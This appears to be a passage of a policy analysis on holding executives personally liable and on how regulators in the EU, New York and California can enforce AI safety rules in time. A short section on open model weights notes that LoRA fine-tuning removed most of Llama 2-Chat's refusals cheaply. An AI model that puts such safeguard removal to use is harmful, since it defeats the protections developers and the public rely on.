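Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim (2022), in *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers*, searched court records and government announcements for cases against drug and medical device executives since 2000. They found 13 prosecutions, involving six companies. All 13 ended in a guilty plea or a conviction, with sentences of up to nine months in prison. The search probably missed some cases. Prosecutors charged Gary Osborn, a pharmacy owner, in 2012, but his pharmacy does not seem to match any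 of the companies the paper describes.

The table shows some of the main cases, including food cases that the study left out. It draws on a review by four defence lawyers (Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues) in *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*, and on accounts from the National Law Review and Mondaq (2020).

| Executives and year of sentence | What the company did | Personal penalty | What prosecutors said they knew |
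|---|---|---|---|
| Three at Purdue Pharma, 2007 | Made misleading claims about the opioid OxyContin | Probation, $34.5 million in total, and exclusion from federal health programmes | No knowledge alleged |
| Four at Synthes, 2011 | Ran unauthorised trials of bone cement, in which patients died | 5 to 9 months in prison | They knew about the trials and the dangers |
| Gary Osborn, 2012 | Sold a pain medication at the wrong strength, causing three deaths | Probation and $100,000 | No knowledge alleged |
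| Eric and Ryan Jensen, 2014 | Sold contaminated melons, which caused 33 deaths | Probation and $150,000 in total | They knew an essential safety step was missing |
| Jack and Peter DeCoster, 2015 | Sold eggs contaminated with salmonella | 3 months in prison and $100,000 each | They ignored earlier positive tests |
| Shaun Thaxter of Indivior, 2020 | Gave a state health programme false safety data | 6 months in prison and $600,000 | Some awareness of misconduct, but no part in sending the data |

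Prosecutors seldom use the doctrine's most controversial feature, the power to convict an executive who knew nothing. Bentivoglio and colleagues want written safeguards because the law doesn't stop prosecutors from using this power more often.

Executives at the largest drug companies also face little threat from the doctrine. Of the 16 biggest settlements over drug companies' violations between 2000 and 2015, only Purdue's led to charges against executives under the doctrine. Daval and colleagues argue that misconduct has been so frequent and severe that the doctrine must deter too little, if it deters at all. They want more prosecutions. Wasserstein and Ellison (2022), writing from the defence side in *No Walk in the Park*, disagree. Frequent misconduct is weak evidence either way, since nobody knows how much there would have been without the doctrine. The doctrine has also been used too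 rarely to show much about what regular prosecutions would achieve.

Convicting three of Purdue Pharma's top executives in 2007 did not reform the company, which pleaded guilty in 2020 to further federal crimes committed between 2007 and 2017. The Sackler family, which owned the company and sat on its board, had faced no charges in 2007.

Executives who lie about safety can receive much longer sentences under ordinary fraud law. Stewart Parnell, head of the Peanut Corporation of America, was sentenced to 28 years in prison in 2015 after a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. The company had issued certificates stating that its products were safe when it had either not tested them or had found contamination. An AI developer that invented safety test results would be doing much the same thing.

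### Who takes the blame and who pays

Critics of personal liability worry that companies will blame middle managers to protect their leaders. The evidence supports this worry in cases where prosecutors have to work out afterwards who was at fault. Prosecutors often let a company avoid conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they suspend charges while it reforms. *Jobs and Punishment*, a study of public attitudes to corporate leniency, cites research showing that only about a third of such agreements with listed companies led to charges against individuals, most of them in middle or low positions. In 2018, five out of 21 agreements led to charges against individuals. The Volkswagen employees sentenced to prison in the United States were an engineer and a manager below board level.

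Food companies show a similar pattern. Food Safety News' *Publisher's Platform* (2026) lists major prosecutions, and the only person named in the case against the cereal maker Kerry is its director of quality assurance. Chipotle paid $25 million over outbreaks that sickened more than 1,100 people, and none of its executives went to jail. The DeCosters and the Jensens led their companies, but these were family businesses whose owners were close to daily operations.

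Assigning responsibility in advance makes it harder to choose a scapegoat later, but it does not guarantee that the most powerful person will be penalised. At TSB, the PRA fined the chief information officer but not the chief executive.

Insurance weakens some, but not all, personal penalties. Most large companies buy insurance that covers executives' legal costs and many settlements, and often promise to reimburse them for what the insurer does not pay. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) reports only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American listed companies paid damages or legal costs with their own money. Outside directors are part-time board members, however, and full-time executives are more exposed.

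Some evidence suggests that this protection makes leaders less careful. Lin, Officer and Zou (2011) found that investors reacted worse to takeovers by Canadian companies that had more of this insurance. But companies that expected to take risks may also have bought more cover. Insurance can't protect executives from prison or a ban from the industry, and British rules forbid financial firms to insure people against fines from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Insurance therefore weakens the case for damages and reimbursable fines much more than the case for prison, bans and fines that executives must pay themselves.

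There is less evidence that able people will refuse senior jobs. Most firms told the PRA that the regime had not stopped them from hiring the people they needed. Some found it harder to recruit from technology companies, where people knew less about the regime, though demand for technology skills was already high. The survey could have missed good candidates who never applied, because the firms had managed to fill their posts. AI developers would be recruiting from technology companies, where banks reported the most difficulty.

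Lawyers can't dilute a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate because the SEC prescribes its wording. But people can sign fixed words without thinking, as the chief executive in Posner's example allegedly did. Several British firms similarly told the Treasury that the yearly certificates for staff below senior managers had become a formality, even though large firms were carrying out thousands of assessments a year. The objection that certificates become a formality is well supported for routine signatures that cover many people, which suggests that an AI law should require few certificates.

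### Fear of punishment or clearer responsibility

Personal liability could work because executives fear punishment, or because each of them knows which problems they are responsible for. Fear can matter when the loss is large and likely. In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied bankers in nineteenth-century New England, who could lose their household's wealth if their banks failed. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Banks run by men with this protection took more risks and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The date of a banker's wedding probably had little to do with how cautious he already was, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than most studies of modern regimes.

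Modern executives face much less certain losses. In the worked example, the executive expects a $20 million bonus and her company has a one-in-ten chance of a penalty. If anyone is charged at only a third of penalised companies, her own chance of being charged is at most one in 30. A personal penalty would have to be as bad for her as losing $600 million to outweigh the bonus. Some people would consider prison that bad, but a fine on the British scale would have almost no effect.

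The PRA's evidence better supports clearer responsibility as the explanation. The PRA attributes most of the regime's success to firms and individuals understanding and carrying out their duties. Managers became less nervous as they got used to the regime, yet nearly all still reported better behaviour in 2020. The PRA also found no clear sign that the regime had led firms to cut bonuses more often after serious failures, so lower pay probably doesn't explain the change.

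Research on American accounts provides similar evidence. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2008) found that companies with weak internal controls had less reliable accruals, and that the accruals became more reliable once auditors confirmed that the companies had fixed the problems. An executive who has to sign for those controls has a reason to find weaknesses in them, whether or not she expects to be prosecuted.

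None of this shows that assigning responsibilities would work without sanctions. British managers may take their statements of responsibilities seriously partly because a regulator can fine or ban them. Clear duties also do little to stop an executive who understands her job and decides to lie. The evidence suggests using assigned duties to prevent carelessness and reserving criminal penalties for deliberate deception.

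### What differs at AI developers

A regulator could supervise AI executives much more closely than the PRA supervises bankers. The PRA received 1,360 applications to approve senior managers in the year to September 2020 and interviewed about 5% of candidates. There are only a few large frontier developers, so an AI regulator might have several dozen people to approve and could interview all of them. But there would be few cases for managers to learn from about what counts as a reasonable step, so the regulator would need to publish detailed guidance. Banning one of the few people who understand a developer's most capable models could also make the company less safe.

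Some AI companies have leaders who are hard to remove. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta. A founder in that position can appoint a compliant head of safety, overrule her and replace her if she objects, so the law has to assign duties to the person with actual control. A personal fine may mean little to a billionaire, and prison or a ban from running the company is more likely to affect a founder. Purdue shows what can happen when a company's hired executives are held liable but the people who control it are not.

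AI differs from financial reporting most in measurement, because AI researchers have nothing like the agreed standards accountants use for revenue. Reed and colleagues point out that personal accountability assumes managers know the risks and can control them, and that AI agents weaken both assumptions. They cite the Mills Review, a report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, which warned that it may become hard to identify who is responsible for a decision made through AI.

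A frontier developer's managers still control who runs a test, which version of the model is tested and what the test environment can connect to. Abarca's case depended on whether he had checked that a supplier was ready, which the PRA could determine without predicting exactly how the computers would fail. A regulator could similarly ask whether the manager in charge of testing had made sure that agents could not reach the internet, even if experts disagreed about how dangerous the agents were.

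## Can regulators act in time, and will their orders hold?

About 40 people in Brussels supervise the safety of the world's most capable AI models. The companies that make those models employ thousands, and some release a new one every few months.

### Staff and budgets

Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put that unit at 36 people just before the office gained its enforcement powers. A second unit handles regulation and compliance. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the two units have 71 people in total, and about 40 more posts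 are expected in 2027.

Even then, the office would have fewer people supervising general-purpose models than the think tank Pour Demain recommended. Its report, cited by Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, called for at least 160 by 2030. The two units would have about 111, and some of those staff will supervise chatbots and other AI systems instead of models.

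In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's budget at €46.5 million. A developer with annual sales of €20 billion takes in that much in about 20 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but can't fine anyone, had £100 million. The EU's rigid pay scales also make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

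A regulator doesn't need as many people as the companies it supervises, because the companies run most of the tests and write the reports. If ten companies made models with systemic risk, the safety unit would have four people for each. Four specialists can read a safety report closely and ask hard questions, but they probably can't evaluate every new model themselves.

New York has to build its enforcement almost from nothing. DIGIT, the state's new AI office, made its first full-time hire in September 2026, when Governor Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, more staff were due to join over the following weeks and months, and employees elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services were already helping. The public can also report suspected safety incidents to DIGIT,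 which may bring in useful tips but adds to the workload of a tiny office.

DIGIT has two advantages over the AI Office. Developers pay its costs, so it can grow without competing for tax revenue. It can also draw on the research centre at Binghamton University, which is backed by $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The state's lawsuits will come from the attorney general's AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. Letitia James, the attorney general, announced it on 17 November 2026. Ten days later, with the RAISE Act due to take effect on 1 January 2027, The Legal 500 reported that she was still looking for attorneys to staff it. Frontier safety will get only part of the unit's time. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) explains that the unit will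 also enforce laws on chatbots, data security and synthetic performers in advertisements, and advise the office's other investigators.

California has no unit of this kind. It relies on the attorney general's existing lawyers, part of a state justice department whose several thousand employees mostly work on other things. Yet California has moved faster than anyone else, and Bonta sued OpenAI 47 days after serving his subpoena. Experienced litigators may matter more than a dedicated unit, at least when the company has already admitted that something went wrong. Proving that a company skipped a test would take more technical skill if nobody had admitted it.

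### Slow procedures and frequent releases

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November, GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The average gap was about two months. The table compares that pace with some government procedures.

| Procedure | Time taken | New models in that time, at one every two months |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on Claude Fable 5, from public release to order (2026) | 3 days | None |
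| California's investigation of OpenAI, from subpoena to lawsuit (2026) | 47 days | None or 1 |
| European Commission's first AI Act requests to its follow-up questions (2026) | 74 days | 1 |
| California's case against Uber and Lyft, from lawsuit to preliminary injunction (2020) | 97 days | 1 or 2 |
| Commission's investigation of Apple under the Digital Markets Act, from opening to fine (2024–2025) | 13 months | 6 |
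| Commission's investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, from opening to fine (2023–2025) | Almost 2 years | About 12 |

The Commission has not yet taken an AI Act case past the first step, the request for information. It might still have to evaluate the model, request a restriction and, if the developer refused, hear its defence before imposing a fine. The Act sets no deadline for finishing any of this.

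The procedure can be much quicker if the developer cooperates, since it could restrict its model the day it receives a request. Companies may also change their behaviour long before a decision. Christoph notes that the Digital Services Act produced no fines in its first year of enforcement against large platforms, but argues that companies took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

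Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), she says the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That would also suit its small staff.

American courts can act sooner. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within days, sometimes without hearing the other side. An order granted that way normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once. The next step is a preliminary injunction, which can last until the trial ends. To get one, a party must usually show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest.

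California's courts make it easier for the state to get an injunction before trial. If the attorney general will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, the courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company, unless the company shows that the order would do it grave damage. Attorney General Rob Bonta can use this rule against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, but not under SB 53, which doesn't provide for injunctions.

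Winning an injunction doesn't guarantee compliance, as California found in 2020. The state sued Uber and Lyft in May for treating their drivers as contractors, and a judge ordered the companies in August to treat them as employees. Both threatened to shut down in California. An appeals court suspended the order, then upheld it in October. In November voters approved a ballot measure that exempted the companies, so they never had to comply. Uber, Lyft and other app businesses had spent about $200 million promoting the measure. A frontier developer that expects Congress to override a state law has a similar reason to delay.

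EU law makes stalling somewhat harder, because an appeal doesn't automatically suspend a European Commission decision. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, asked the EU's General Court to suspend its duties under the Digital Markets Act while it appealed. The court's president refused in February 2024 because the company had not shown that the matter was urgent.

### What interim measures could add

Interim measures are temporary orders that a regulator issues before it has fully proved its case. Under EU competition law, the European Commission can impose them if it finds, on a first look, that a company has broken the rules and that waiting could do serious and irreparable damage to competition. It rarely does so, and its 2019 order against the chip maker Broadcom was the first in almost two decades. That order came 16 weeks after the Commission opened its investigation and required Broadcom to stop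 enforcing certain contract terms.

The AI Act doesn't give the Commission power to order interim measures against model providers. The Digital Services Act does allow interim measures, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that law. The Commission could therefore issue an urgent order if ChatGPT threatened serious damage to its users. But Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, cited in the newsletter, notes that the Digital Services Act doesn't regulate how companies build or train their models. It would be of little use against a developer that skipped a test for biological risks.

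Interim measures must come early to remove the profit from a violation. In the worked example, the early launch earned the developer about $2.7 million a day. If the Commission halted sales after 16 weeks, the time it took to act against Broadcom, the developer would have made about $306 million. If a court halted them after two weeks, it would have made $38 million. European legislators could give the Commission a short-term power to hold back a model until the developer has run a promised test. A mistaken order would do little harm, because the developer could end it by running the test.

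Even a late order can be useful if it concerns a duty that continues from one model to the next, such as isolating test environments. Daily penalties, where a regulator can impose them, make it expensive to delay compliance.

### Whether the state laws will survive

On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* explains. The Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force to bring these challenges. In an early account, the consulting firm ML Strategies found no public sign that the task force had begun enforcement.

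To defeat a state law, the department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute. The government could argue that the state laws burden trade between states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although most of the farms affected were in other states.

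A free speech argument might do better. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech. A developer could similarly object to publishing its opinions about catastrophic risk. California could reply that test results are closer to ordinary product safety information. If the developer won, the state might lose the published safety frameworks that many of its penalties depend on.

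The order also threatens states' broadband funding, according to the magazine Government Technology, but that threat hasn't had much effect on frontier AI laws so far. Hochul signed New York's law eight days after the order, and Illinois followed seven months later.

Congress has a stronger power, called preemption, because a valid federal statute can override state law even if the states object. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Preemption remains an open question because any federal safety law has to settle whether it is a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which lets them be stricter.

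Representative Lori Trahan has reworked her FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were shorter than California's 15 days, it would replace California's, but Illinois could keep any audit rules stricter than the federal ones. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

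### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

The Senate's negotiations had stalled by late September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had not agreed on a bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Democrats then won both chambers. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will have at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

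Those majorities are large, but the Democrats still could not make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so they need four Republicans. To override a veto by Trump, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if every member votes and no Democrat defects. According to WFTV, a Florida television station, Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation. Cruz hopes the parties can still find common ground on catastrophic risk.

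Democrats also have to agree among themselves. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that the leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, and mandatory incident reporting. Lawmakers have not agreed on whether to preempt state laws or whether the Senate needs a new AI committee. Senator John Hickenlooper wants one, while some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a similar panel in their own chamber because they would lose influence.

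Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes widely differing proposals for AI legislation. Senator Mark Warner wants federal standards experts to lead model testing. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has just won a seat in the House, proposes independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them.

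Congress could get around a veto by attaching AI rules to a bill the president needs, as members of both parties are trying to do by adding chip export controls to the annual defence bill. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats look for overlap with the White House's legislative framework, which covers subjects such as protecting children and intellectual property. That might produce a law, but it would contain little about weapons or loss of control.

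Congressional committees can also subpoena companies without the president's consent. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups plan to examine whether AI companies have disclosed their safety incidents. Committees can't fine anyone for what they find, but state attorneys general can use whatever the committees publish. Thirteen new attorneys general take office in January, and some of them campaigned on AI safety.

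### Model weights that anyone can copy

An order to withdraw a model works only if somebody can switch it off. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can save them and run the model on their own machines. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte and fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but others stayed in circulation. Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish describe removing most of a later Meta model's refusals with one chip and less than $200.

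Regulators still have some leverage after a model's weights are published, because the largest models are expensive to run. A terabyte of weights needs about eight of the most advanced chips, in a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. If governments told hosting sites and cloud companies not to offer a dangerous model, most casual users would lose access. But a hostile state or a well-funded group could buy its own server, and smaller models run on a laptop.

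A regulator has to act before an open model is published. If a developer publishes first and tests later, the regulator can fine it, but withdrawing the model won't fix the problem. European law partly reflects this. It exempts some openly published models from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk.

### Leaving the market or moving elsewhere

Moving its headquarters does little to exempt a developer from these laws. The AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU. New York's law covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the location of a company's headquarters doesn't determine whether the law applies. A developer that moved to Texas but kept serving customers in New York could still have to register in New York.

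A developer could give up its European customers, but that would usually cost more than obeying the law. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in worldwide turnover sells $4 billion of that in Europe, at a 30% profit margin. Leaving would cost it $1.2 billion a year in profit, twice the maximum fine of $600 million. If it sold only $1 billion there, its European profit would be $300 million, and leaving would be cheaper than paying the maximum fine every year. Because the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, the threat to leave is most believable from a large company with few European customers.

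Companies have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Companies delay launches more often than they leave. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU in December 2023, five months after the United States, because of uncertainty about European rules.

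A company's departure from Europe may not protect anyone from catastrophic risks. If a developer stopped selling a model there but continued elsewhere, someone in another country could still use it to make a pathogen that spread to Europe. The Commission would also lose most of its power to question the company.

Regulators can reach developers more easily through their suppliers. Many developers rent computing power from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and most use Nvidia's chips. Legislators could require these suppliers to identify their largest customers and stop serving any developer that defied a safety order. The US government already controls access to chips for other reasons. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at closing a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Nvidia has since said it will make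 some foreign cloud companies verify where its chips are.

Enforcement under the same controls can be slow. Lau and colleagues describe how Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department didn't put Megaspeed on its export blacklist until November 2026. The EU also can't easily use this approach on its own, because most of the important suppliers are American.

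### American trade pressure

The Commission supervises mainly American companies, and Trump treats its fines as attacks on the United States. After it fined Google €890 million in July 2026, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington might see enforcement of the AI Act the same way.

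Retaliation could cost Europe far more than a fine would cost a developer. The EU sells more than €500 billion of goods to the United States each year. If trade stayed the same, an extra US tariff of one percentage point would add about €5 billion in duties, while the Commission could fine the developer in the worked example at most $600 million. American importers would pay some of that €5 billion, but European exporters would lose sales.

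In September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner delayed a fine against Google's advertising business for several days because of concerns about American tariffs. Washington has also put pressure on individuals. In December 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, the US government barred former commissioner Thierry Breton and four other Europeans from entering the country over their roles in regulating or monitoring online speech.

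Still, the Commission issued the Google fine and has imposed others since. Trade pressure seems more likely to delay its decisions and reduce its fines than to stop enforcement. Uuk's newsletter cites a New York Times report that commissioners had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation, because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries didn't follow. Commissioners might find it easier to request a narrow safety measure, since it brings in no money and an American company could accept it without admitting fault.

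### Governments that rely on the companies they regulate

A regulator may also hesitate because its government needs the model. In May 2026 the main political groups in the European Parliament warned about relying on foreign models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. If European agencies used a model to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, an order to withdraw it could leave those hospitals and grids more exposed to attack. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, has said the Commission may restrict a model "in extreme cases" (Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*).

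The United States depends on its developers in a different way. The Associated Press reports that Trump sees the industry as critical to global competition and as a driver of the stock market. An official who halted a leading model might be blamed for a fall in share prices the same day, but nobody would notice if the halt had prevented a disaster.

A government's dependence on a company doesn't always protect that company. In its dispute with Anthropic over military use, the Defense Department was willing to lose access to Claude, a model it relied on, because other developers could offer a replacement. Governments can keep the option of dropping a supplier by buying from at least two and testing in advance whether their essential systems can switch between them.
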